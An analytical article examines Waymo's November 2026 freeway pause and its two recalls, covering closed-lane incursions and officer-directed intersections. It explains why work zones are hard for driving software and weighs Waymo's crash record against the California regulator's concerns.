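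In a statement that Wilkins quotes, Waymo called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it moved into "more complex driving environments". Recalls have become routine for the company. The Next Web counted June's recall as its sixth, so these were at least its seventh and eighth. But closed freeway lanes were hardly a new environment for Waymo. It had carried paying passengers on freeways for a year, with a ten-week break, and had already recalled its cars once because they drove into work zones.

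The same statement called the recalls voluntary, as Waymo had called the one in June. But in its letter acknowledging the June recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote that Waymo would conduct it "pursuant to Federal law".

### Why pause outside California?

The best reason for pausing nationwide was that Waymo's cars run the same software everywhere. If the software misreads a row of cones near Burlingame, it can misread a similar row in Phoenix or Miami. Waymo knew the problem wasn't limited to California, because six of the 13 incursions in the spring had happened in Phoenix. Some of the autumn incursions may also have happened outside the state.

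Federal defect law, which applies in every state, gave Waymo another reason to pause nationwide. The DMV's finding did not bind NHTSA, but Waymo would have struggled to explain why software that a state regulator had just called an imminent hazard was safe on Interstate 10. NHTSA announced its inquiry into the school bus recall the week of the pause. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

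Waymo would also have faced much more blame for an injury after 11 November than before it. If one of its cars had hit a road worker in Austin the following week, the worker's lawyers could have pointed out that Waymo had kept its cars on freeways despite California's warning. Losing freeway rides in three markets for a few months was minor compared with that risk.

The case against the wider pause is that it moves some of the risk to city streets, where trips take longer and pass more pedestrians and cyclists. To compare the risks properly, Waymo would need its own crash rates for freeways and for the streets that replace them. Without those figures, pausing was the more cautious choice, because a car moving at freeway speed among people on foot can easily kill someone.

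It is less certain that Waymo would have paused without the DMV's order. In May, its safety committee stopped freeway driving one day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In November, Waymo kept offering freeway rides after the Burlingame incursion on the 5th and after three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on the 9th, then stopped on the day of the order. The committee may have needed two days to review the latest incursions, but the timing suggests the order was at least the immediate cause.

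### Longer trips and slower airport runs

In the five markets, the pause affected only the customers Waymo had approved for freeway rides when it reopened them in July. Those customers went back to the routes that other riders already had.

The difference was largest on long trips, which could take about twice as long on ordinary streets, as in the 2023 race across Phoenix. Slower trips also keep each car busy longer, so other customers may wait longer for a pick-up. Waymo has not published average journey or waiting times from before and after the pause, so the size of this effect is unknown.

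The pause mattered most to airport passengers. Da Costa noted in *Waymo Recalls 4,000 Robotaxis Due To Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, a report on the June recall, that the earlier pause had also affected airport trips. Waymo claimed that taking the freeway could make a trip from Sky Harbor to north Scottsdale 50 per cent faster, which could mean either a 50 per cent higher speed or half the travel time. A 30-minute freeway trip would take 45 minutes on ordinary streets under the first reading and an hour under the second.

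Waymo could still reach the airports without using freeways. It served Sky Harbor before it offered any freeway rides to the public, and it did not announce an end to airport service in November. A passenger going from San Francisco to San Jose's airport could choose between a very long ride in a Waymo and a much shorter one with Uber or Lyft.

### Two recalls on one day

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on Thursday 19 November and announced them the next day. Hogan's article treats them as a single recall with two parts, but Waymo's statement is clear that there were two. They have different defects, and only one had a finished remedy. Rivers, Wilkins and Claims Journal give these details:

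| | Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | Intersections where people direct traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | A car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it | A car may fail to stay stopped when an officer has signalled it to stop |
| Vehicles | 4,488, with fifth- and sixth-generation systems | 4,488, with fifth- and sixth-generation systems |
| Reported harm | No collisions or injuries | One collision |
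| Interim limit | No driverless freeway driving | None reported |
| Remedy | Still in development on 30 November | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The total suggests that the recalls cover the whole fleet. If so, the closed-lane recall includes cars in places such as Nashville and Atlanta, where Waymo had never offered the public freeway rides. That would make sense if Waymo defined the recall by software, as it did in June.

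The total was 617 higher than in June. Some of the increase came from new cars and some from the sixth-generation system, which the earlier recall had left out.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances", in Claims Journal's paraphrase. Lane closures are not unusual, although Waymo's cars may mishandle only a small share of those they pass. Wilkins attributes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes to the DMV, but he links to the federal recall report, so the words are almost certainly Waymo's. If so, Waymo told a regulator that its software had failed to recognise the closures.

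The June recall report published by NHTSA used the words "drive at speed", but accounts of the November filing say only that a car may continue driving. If Waymo dropped the words deliberately, that would be some evidence that the June software had slowed the cars behind the cones. But reporters may have left the detail out.

Another open question is whether the three cars involved in the 9 November incursions had Waymo's latest software. According to the two recalls, Waymo completed the update for hand-directed intersections on 6 November, the same day as its closed-lane change. It may have sent out both in one release, in which case every car had the closed-lane change by then and the incursions happened despite it. If the releases were separate, the closed-lane change may still have been spreading through the fleet on 9 November.

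Waymo is responding to the defect by keeping its cars off freeways for now. Rivers compares this with Waymo's interim limits after the spring floods. The pause should prevent further freeway incursions without relying on the software to recognise cones.

Waymo has not described the permanent remedy, and it isn't obvious what it can add to the wide-ranging June repair. It could retrain the software on the autumn closures, or close a whole stretch of freeway to its fleet as soon as one car reports cones there. The June software came quickly and the incursions still returned, so a late fix is not in itself a bad sign.

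If Waymo met the federal deadline of five working days, it decided that the closed-lane fault was a safety defect no earlier than 12 November, the day after it paused freeway rides. In the spring, it made that decision 20 days after the pause. Waymo was probably quicker this time because it already knew about the fault.

### Obeying an officer the car can no longer see

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand, for instance when the lights have failed or a crowd is leaving a stadium. Drivers must follow these signals even when they contradict the traffic lights. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Claims Journal does not say where this happened, what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt.

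Rivers' summary, that the cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals, suggests how the collision happened. The following sequence is a guess, but it fits both accounts. An officer holds up a hand and the car stops, then a bus passes between them and the sensors no longer detect the officer. Because the software relies too heavily on what the sensors detect at that moment, it goes back to the ordinary rules, and the car sets off if the light is green.

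The car therefore has to keep following an instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it, but only until the instruction ends. If it drops the instruction too soon, it drives into traffic that the officer is waving through, and if it keeps following it for too long, it sits at a green light after the officer has left. A human driver decides by noticing why the officer disappeared. The driver keeps waiting if a bus is in the way, but follows the lights again if the officer is walking back to a patrol car. Waymo has not said how its update makes this distinction.

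Hogan lists some harder cases, including a person who isn't a police officer waving a robotaxi through a red light, and an officer sending traffic on a detour that leads onto a freeway. The DMV has barred driverless Waymos from California freeways since 11 November, so a car that follows the officer's detour up the ramp enters a road where it is barred, and one that doesn't may block everyone behind it. The car could contact remote assistance staff for help, but the officer would still have to wait for the answer.

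Waymo had finished this update before it filed the recall, so the cars stayed in service. As with the school bus recall of December 2025, the filing was mostly a public record of a completed repair. Hogan writes that "the recall is handled with a software update", which was true of the intersections but not yet of the closed lanes.

Neither recall clearly covers the incident on Interstate 280, which Rivers and Hogan both discuss alongside the recalls. That incident involved a traffic break, while the recalls concern closed lanes and intersections. Waymo could therefore complete both recalls and still not meet the DMV's condition that its cars respond safely to emergency vehicles.

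### Freeway service in early December

By 5 December 2026, neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a return of driverless freeway rides in California, and Waymo had not announced one in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the closed-lane remedy was still unfinished. According to Sataua, Waymo had said only that it was working with officials to return to freeways.

Waymo must now satisfy the California DMV that it has corrected its cars' behaviour, and it must also resolve the new recall. The recall has probably strengthened the DMV's legal position, because an open federal recall is a separate ground for restricting a permit.

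Outside California, Waymo can decide when to resume, though resuming would be hard to justify before it has a remedy for the defect it reported to NHTSA. Freeway rides may therefore return first in Phoenix, as they did in July, or in Miami or Austin. The spring pause lasted ten weeks. Another of that length would end on 20 January 2027, but a longer one seems more likely because Waymo now has to fix a fault that remained after its first repair.

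## Why freeway work zones are hard for an automated driver

Waymo has told the public little about why its cars kept entering closed lanes. It said that in the spring incursions the cars had missed closures, ranked hazards wrongly, or both, and its November explanation was just as brief. Engineers outside the company cannot inspect the Waymo Driver, but several groups have published tests of other driving software in work zones. Those tests help show which steps are difficult, though they can't establish what went wrong on US 101.

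Human drivers find work zones difficult too. In 2022, 891 people died in US work zones, including 742 drivers and passengers, according to federal figures cited in *WZPlanner*, a Carnegie Mellon University study (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Other companies' driving systems have also failed in work zones. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists a Tesla that crossed a temporary barrier in 2017, a Cruise robotaxi that entered a construction site in 2023, and a Xiaomi car that failed to slow for highway roadworks in 2025, in a crash that killed three people. The Tesla and the Xiaomi were using driver-assistance systems, with a person at the wheel.

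### A map that is wrong for one night

Waymo's software uses a map of where the lanes should be, so information about a closure has to come from a road agency's notice or the car's sensors. A notice gives the planned time and place, but crews start late, finish early and move their cones along the road as they work. The car makes a needless detour if the crew has cancelled a listed closure, and it arrives at a closed lane that its map shows as open if the crew starts before the listed time.

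Even a long-running work zone can change quickly. To build a dataset of highway work zones, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026, *WorkIng*) drove through one German site by day and again by night about a week later, and the layout had changed slightly by then.

*Improving Autonomous Vehicle Mapping and Navigation in Work Zones* (2023) describes a prototype that uses the paths of human drivers to help correct the map. If every vehicle in the past ten minutes has left the right-hand lane at the same point, that lane is probably closed. This method works poorly for the first cars to arrive after a crew sets out its cones, and late at night there may be few other vehicles to learn from.

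An outdated map can also lead a car towards the closed lane. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos from 17 American cities into simulated work-zone scenes and tested five planners in them. A planner is the part of the driving software that chooses a path. The planners received the map and the positions of other road users directly, so they did not have to interpret camera images. Even so, the best scored 57.5 out of 100 and the worst 17.7.

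The researchers then changed their definition of where a car could drive. The best planner left the permitted area in 17.8 per cent of runs when they allowed only the lanes along the human driver's route, but in 1.2 per cent when they allowed every lane on the map. So in about one run in six, the planner used a mapped lane that the human driver had not. Some of those lanes may have been open, because a driver can use only one at a time. The result still fits the researchers' explanation that following the centre of a mapped lane helps on a normal road but is a poor strategy in a work zone.

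These planners had learned from or been tuned on ordinary driving, and most of the scenes were slow. The full set covers 724.5 kilometres in 35.2 hours, an average of about 13 miles an hour, so most of it can't be free-flowing freeway traffic. It is better evidence about driving with outdated maps than about driving at freeway speeds.

### From single cones to a closed area

Software has to interpret a closure's warning signs, arrow board and cones together, although it may see them several seconds apart. They also vary widely between work zones. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) contains images of more than 5,000 American work zones, with 360 different texts on the temporary signs and message boards.

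They also tested object detectors built to recognise almost anything from a written description. The better one scored 4.2 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that rises with objects found and falls with false reports. A detector trained on the new images scored 30.4. Detection isn't enough, though, because an instruction can change while the worker and the sign stay in place. In one of their video sequences, a worker holds up a "STOP" sign, a truck passes, and the worker turns the sign round to "SLOW".

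Xie and colleagues measured how much training on work zones matters. Their car carried six cameras and a lidar, and their detection score runs from 0 to 100:

| Training material | Lidar only | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---:|---:|
| The work zone itself | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary driving | 55.8 | 15.7 |
| Simulated driving, mostly work zones | 18.4 | 19.1 |

All the scores are for real daytime driving through the site. Without work-zone training, the detector that used both kinds of sensor did much worse than the one with lidar alone, so adding sensors doesn't by itself solve the problem. The training and test recordings in the first row came from the same construction site, so the detectors may have partly learned features of that site, which would exaggerate the benefit of work-zone training.

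Cones and barriers are also small targets. In the daytime recordings, each item of work-zone equipment returned an average of 89 laser points, compared with 481 for a car. Waymo has more sensors than these researchers, and far more training material because its cars pass through thousands of work zones a day. The scores therefore don't show how well Waymo's software detects cones.

Once the software has detected the cones, it must determine which side of them is closed. Sahu and colleagues describe an older method that draws a single outline around a group of cones, like a rubber band stretched around pegs. If cones stand on both sides of an open lane, the outline covers the lane and the road appears blocked. Software that groups too few cones makes the opposite mistake and treats the gap between each pair as an opening.

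Their own software predicts the boundaries directly, without grouping cones first. When an early version misclassified a boundary, it most often confused a work-zone boundary with a lane boundary. This could be serious on a freeway, where a car is allowed to cross a painted lane line to overtake. Software that detected the whole row of cones but classed it as a lane line would treat the lane behind the cones as one the car could enter.

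### Stopping distance and the gaps between cones

A car's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the rate at which it slows. The figures below assume a reaction time of one second and braking at 16 feet per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. That is firm braking on a dry road. The cone spacing is the national manual's guidance for a straight closure, two feet for each mile an hour.

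| | 65 miles an hour | 25 miles an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance covered before braking | 95 ft | 37 ft |
| Braking distance | 284 ft | 42 ft |
| Total stopping distance | 379 ft | 79 ft |
| Spacing between cones | 130 ft | 50 ft |
| Gaps passed while stopping | 2.9 | 1.6 |

A car traveling at 65 miles an hour needs nearly five times as much distance to stop as one traveling at 25, and the cones on a freeway are farther apart. Suppose the software needs to detect three cones before it treats them as a line. Those cones span 260 feet on the freeway and 100 feet on the slower road. To stop before the first cone, the car must detect the third from about 640 feet away at 65 miles an hour, compared with 180 feet at 25.

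Waymo says its newest sensors reach up to 500 metres (about 1,640 feet), so range alone shouldn't be the problem when the view is clear, but traffic often blocks it. In some of Xie and colleagues' simulated scenes, a vehicle directly ahead hides the signs and barriers. A car two seconds behind a truck at 65 miles an hour is 190 feet behind it. If the truck changes lanes at the last moment to avoid a cone, the car has half the distance it needs to stop.

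Published detection scores are of little use for judging this problem. Xie and colleagues counted only objects within about 54 metres (177 feet) of the car along each axis, less than half the freeway stopping distance in the table. A detector could get a perfect score on their test and still recognise every closure too late to stop at 65 miles an hour.

The Bay Area cars in May only had to stay in their lane and did not need to stop, because the closed lane was next to theirs. Whether a car can slip between two cones depends on its speed. In a 130-foot gap, a car 15 feet long and 6.5 feet wide can travel 115 feet while it crosses the line of cones. At 65 miles an hour that takes 1.2 seconds, so the car must move sideways at about 5.4 feet a second. An ordinary lane change, 12 feet in about four seconds, averages 3 feet a second.

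At 30 miles an hour, the car has 2.6 seconds and needs to move sideways at only 2.5 feet a second. A car in slow, merging traffic can therefore enter a closed lane with an ordinary lane change, while one at full speed has to swerve or find a wider gap. This fits Elliot Slade's account of his ride in May, in which the car sped up after going through the cones. However, Waymo has not published how fast any car was going when it crossed them.

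### Which hazard comes first

After a car detects a closure, its software still has to weigh it against everything else on the road. Waymo disclosed that in May its software may have ranked other freeway hazards above the work zone. The company did not name those hazards or explain why the software might have ranked them higher.

Developers can set such rankings by writing explicit rules or by training a planner to learn them from recordings of human drivers. In the Dash2Sim tests, a rule-based planner scored 53.0, and the three purely learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7. A learned planner with a rule-based safety check scored highest. Rules seem to transfer to strange layouts better than imitation does, but the rule-based planner was very cautious, and too much caution can also be risky on a freeway.

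*WorkDrive* (2026) identifies a possible weakness in training a planner to imitate human drivers. The existing recordings show where a driver went but not why. A driver may cross a lane line because cones lead that way or because a truck has braked, and a planner that learns only the path can confuse the two. It proposes adding the reasons to the training data.

Dash2Sim (Ghosh et al.) gives some evidence that a planner gains little from writing out its reasoning before it chooses a path. After training on work zones, the planner's predicted path was on average 0.82 metres from the human driver's when it wrote out its reasoning, and 0.81 metres when it gave only the answer. Training made far more difference, cutting the answer-only error from 1.39 metres to 0.81. But the test measured only the next four seconds of driving, and a planner could stay close to the driver's path on average while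 still making a rare, dangerous choice at the cones.

Models that combine images and language might also recognise an unfamiliar scene from general knowledge. Liao and colleagues tested six such models and reported that they failed to plan a correct path in 68 per cent of work-zone cases. A path counted as a failure if it was far enough from the human driver's path in the image, so some of the failures may have been safe alternatives. The models included GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026, and current models would probably do better.

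Large models can also be slow to process what the car sees. Sahu and colleagues found that SimLingo, a driving model trained partly on language, took 0.73 seconds to process each view on a desktop graphics card. A car at 65 miles an hour travels 69 feet in that time. Their own much smaller model took about a hundredth of a second and got a better overall driving score, although it completed slightly fewer routes without a fault. The simulated cars drove at about 20 miles an hour, so the study did not test freeway driving.

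### After the car has entered

A car that has entered a closed lane cannot easily return to traffic. If it stops, it may block the crew's trucks, but it is no longer moving among workers. If it continues, it has to go slowly and look for an opening. To rejoin traffic, it must cross the cones again into a lane where other vehicles may be moving much faster.

A car that has slowed to 15 miles an hour beside traffic moving at 65 needs about 12 seconds to match that speed at a brisk acceleration of 6 feet per second squared. In that time, a vehicle coming up behind gains about 450 feet on it, so the car needs a gap longer than that, which is rare where traffic is merging into fewer lanes. The car can't reduce the gap it needs by speeding up behind the cones first, because workers may be there.

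The software also has to detect when the car is on the wrong side of the cones. According to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), most detection systems analyze each camera image separately and do not distinguish a car approaching a work zone from one entering, passing through or leaving it. A single image can be ambiguous, since a car with cones to its right and a barrier to its left could be in the open lane or the closed one. To tell which, the software has to track whether the car has crossed the cones.

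The lower speed and extra remote assistance in Waymo's June remedy don't help if the car is in a closed lane but classifies it as open.

### Flooded roads and school buses

Two earlier recalls help show whether the weakness is limited to work zones. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, because of a defect, its vehicles tended to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

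Waymo did not say what caused this behaviour. The mention of higher-speed roads suggests that the software weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping and being hit from behind. If that inference is right, the flood case was a ranking fault like the one Waymo suspected in the Bay Area. Waymo's interim limits kept its cars away from likely floods, and NHTSA required the company to add a description of the permanent remedy to its report.

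The cause of the school bus fault is much clearer. Waymo's software has a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In some cases, a car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, but the software then calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while the bus was still stopped.

The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

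| Case | What the car detected | What it did | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus | Stopped or slowed, then went on too early | The software judged that the car was blocking a priority vehicle |
| Closed ramps, April 2026 | Apparently nothing unusual | Drove past the signs | The software did not recognise the signs |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The water | Slowed, then drove on | None given |
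| Closed lanes, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Drove between the cones | Missed work zone, wrong ranking or both |

The school bus and flood cases show that Waymo's cars can detect a hazard, begin to respond correctly and then abandon that response. The November recall over officers directing traffic seems to involve the same pattern. This weakness is not limited to work zones, and better cone detection would not fix it.

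The Phoenix cars behaved differently because they never recognised the closure. Work zones are probably unusually hard to recognise. A school bus looks much the same everywhere and has its own flashing lights, while the software has to infer a closed lane from separate objects.

In *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways*, Torchinsky (2026) argues more broadly that "edge cases are just life" and that driving requires an understanding of what people are doing and expect of others. Most drivers who see a line of patrol cars across a freeway know to stay back, even if nobody has taught them about traffic breaks. He is right that edge cases are common when taken together. But the school bus fault had a specific cause in one software release, and attributing it to a general lack of understanding would not have helped Waymo's engineers find what to repair.

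The flood recall also raises a doubt about the June remedy for work zones. In May, Waymo reported as a defect that its cars slowed for deep water but didn't stop. Its June remedy includes having cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. The situations differ because stopping in an open freeway lane is dangerous. But a slow car can still hit a worker, so whether the remedy works depends on what the car does after slowing, which Waymo has not described in detail.

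### How a fix can pass its tests and fail on the road

Waymo's school bus repair is the best-documented example of a successful test that did not predict what happened on the road. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers found why its cars were passing stopped school buses and wrote a correction, which the company began sending out on 5 November "following successful validation". The cars still passed some stopped buses after that, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Some of the later cases may have had a different cause that the correction was not meant to address.

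A test built from known failures mainly shows that the software can now handle those failures. Sahu and colleagues measured how well their software found work-zone boundaries, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false boundaries. It scored 0.72 in the simulated towns it had trained in but 0.17 in four towns it had not seen, so testing only in the familiar towns would have greatly overstated how well it worked in new ones. Adding lidar made almost no difference to the scores.

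A system can also do well in simulation and poorly on real roads. The lidar detector that Xie and colleagues trained in simulation scored 94.7 in a simulated town that was not in its training data, but 18.4 on the real motorway. Waymo builds many of its simulations from its own recordings, so the gap between its simulated and real results is presumably much smaller, but the company has not published a comparable figure.

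The same software can also look safer or more dangerous depending on how the simulator moves other traffic. If the simulator replays a recording, the vehicle behind keeps its recorded speed even when the new software makes the car brake sooner. One planner in the Dash2Sim tests had collisions in 51.8 per cent of runs when other vehicles followed their recordings, and in 39.1 per cent when they reacted to the car.

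It is also hard to know how many kinds of failure remain. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at about

n₁/n,

where n is the number of independent failures so far and n₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The 13 spring incursions look like plenty of material, but cars that fail at the same closure are not independent. If the 13 happened at three closures with three different layouts, both n and n₁ are 3, and the estimate is 100 per cent. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. They would also be too few to show that a repair covers most of the layouts that confuse the software.

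Software fixes made for one place can still help in others. When Ghosh and colleagues trained their Dash2Sim planner on scenes from Los Angeles alone, its predictions improved in 15 of the other 16 cities. Its average error fell from 1.39 to 0.94 metres. Training on ten cities reduced the error to 0.82 metres, and adding more cities helped little. Waymo's software should therefore improve with each new set of closures, but perhaps by less each time.

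A later software change can undo a repair that worked. The feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses was harmless until another part of the software changed. A company that frequently changes its software has to repeat old tests on each release, and those tests may not include the situation in which two features conflict. Waymo has not said whether a later release weakened the June remedy for work zones. Such a release is one possible reason for the autumn incursions, and layouts that the June tests did not include are another.

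Before the freeway launch, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon questioned how far Waymo's low-speed record applied to freeways. After the June recall, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he also criticised how the company handles such repairs. He asked why Waymo had not treated its quick fixes as recalls from the start, and how many other quick fixes the public had never heard of.

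In the statement that Wilkins quotes, Waymo described the November recalls as standard safety steps. That description is reasonable for a fault that engineers correct before anyone is at risk, but less convincing for one that returns after a recall, because road workers bear the risk while Waymo refines the software.

Koopman's question applies most strongly to Phoenix. Waymo did not report a defect to NHTSA after the April incursions there until June, after the Bay Area incursions. A recall in April might not have prevented the Bay Area incursions, since those cars failed in a different way, but it would have let road crews and outside engineers know about the problem beforehand.

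## Whether Waymo's crash record answers the DMV

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that over those miles they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. These figures are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but they show little about how safely the cars drive around closed freeway lanes, because Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison and driving past road workers without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash.

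### How Waymo builds the comparison

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Waymo counts its crashes from those reports, regardless of fault, and divides them by its mileage. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. It then weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

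The reduction in injury crashes is

1 − 0.67/3.77 = 0.82,

where 0.67 is Waymo's number of injury crashes per million miles and 3.77 is the human benchmark. In total, Waymo had about 183 such crashes, against roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers.

The benchmark includes an upward adjustment because people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, but the published figures imply only three serious crashes, against about 58 expected. With so few crashes, a standard 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent.

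The benchmark is probably unfair to Waymo because it doesn't adjust for time of day. Human drivers crash far more often per mile after midnight, and Waymo's fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company post, describes a peer-reviewed Waymo study that matched the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by hour and day as well as place. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than that benchmark, and 189 of the avoided crashes fell between 8 pm and 4 am.

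### What outside researchers found

The most useful independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised automated vehicles. They judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, because companies must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

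The result varied a lot by city. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because the IIHS researchers used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars did much of their driving in the dense city, where people crash more often.

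Injury rates are also hard to compare because many driverless cars are empty, while a human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

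If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would be 72 per cent instead of 82. This estimate is rough because Jang's data are older and include other companies. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. Empty seats therefore explain some of Waymo's advantage, but far from all of it. They also don't protect road workers, because a car hits just as hard without passengers.

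A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles also found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were nearly as large when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the research isn't fully independent.

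Outsiders are more willing to accept the main result than to say it settles the matter. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute also warned that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. This limit matters in work zones because the map is wrong there.

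### None of the comparison is about freeways

Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them during the years studied. Waymo's own comparison runs to June 2026 and covers seven months in which the company offered freeway rides, except during the spring pause. It still excludes freeways because, the company says, it has only "limited miles" on them.

Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, but if it compares only street driving, as it says, the 271.3 million miles appear to include few freeway miles or none. Dividing the 1,024 expected injury crashes by the benchmark of 3.77 per million miles gives about 272 million miles, so the comparison covers practically the whole total.

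One could argue that a driver who is safer on streets should also be safer on freeways. The types of crash that Waymo avoids give that argument only partial support:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
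| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the avoided crashes were at intersections, which freeways don't have. Without the intersection, pedestrian and cyclist crashes, the table has 407 expected crashes and 133 actual ones, a reduction of 67 per cent. That would still be a large benefit. But among the large categories, the reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which are a major risk on freeways. Waymo can do less about these because other drivers cause many of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 per cent less often.

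The table also contains the best evidence in Waymo's favor on work zones. Its cars very rarely hit pedestrians or fixed objects, so a car that enters a closed lane by mistake might still avoid the people and machinery in it. That may be why no incursion is known to have hurt anyone. But Waymo recorded these results at street speeds, and a car needs much more distance to stop on a freeway.

### Reimer's objection

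Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, raised a different objection a week after the order. He told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so a record built up over years may not describe the cars now on the road.

Waymo answers that it drives much more than it used to, so recent versions dominate the record. This is largely true. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37 per cent of the total came from the first half of 2026. Waymo adds that splitting the mileage by software version would leave too few crashes in each part for a reliable comparison. The reduction in serious-injury crashes also grew, from 92 per cent in Waymo's analysis of the first 170 million miles to 95 per cent in its latest one. If new releases were making street driving much more dangerous,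 that figure would probably have fallen.

But Reimer's objection is much stronger for specific faults than for the overall crash rate. The August 2025 software release made cars drive past stopped school buses, and Waymo knew of no collision it had caused. A crash record could not have revealed that fault, however many miles it covered. Waymo installed its work-zone repair between 16 and 29 June, and the published record ends on 30 June, so almost none of the mileage comes from the repaired software and none from the autumn, when the incursions returned.

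Reimer accepts human drivers as a baseline for safety but says robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer" before they expand. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo already meets his standard for serious injuries on streets, where its rate is about a twentieth of the human rate. It falls short when all injuries are counted, because human drivers crash only 5.6 times as often. Reimer is describing what the public will expect of a machine, and a company could reasonably answer that a car twice as safe as a human driver would already save many lives.

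### How an average can hide a dangerous setting

If incursions continued at the autumn rate of 11 in 40 days, there would be about 100 a year. If one in 20 injured a road worker, five workers would be injured each year. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. At the published rates, Waymo would have 134 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have 754. The five worker injuries would raise Waymo's total to 139, and the company could still report 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

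The effect would be easier to see if all five injuries were serious, because the reduction in serious-injury crashes would fall from 95 to about 83 per cent. Most people would still call that excellent. In both cases, the average would look good while the cars kept injuring workers through a fault Waymo already knew about. The one-in-20 chance is invented, but the same problem arises whenever a dangerous setting makes up a tiny part of the driving.

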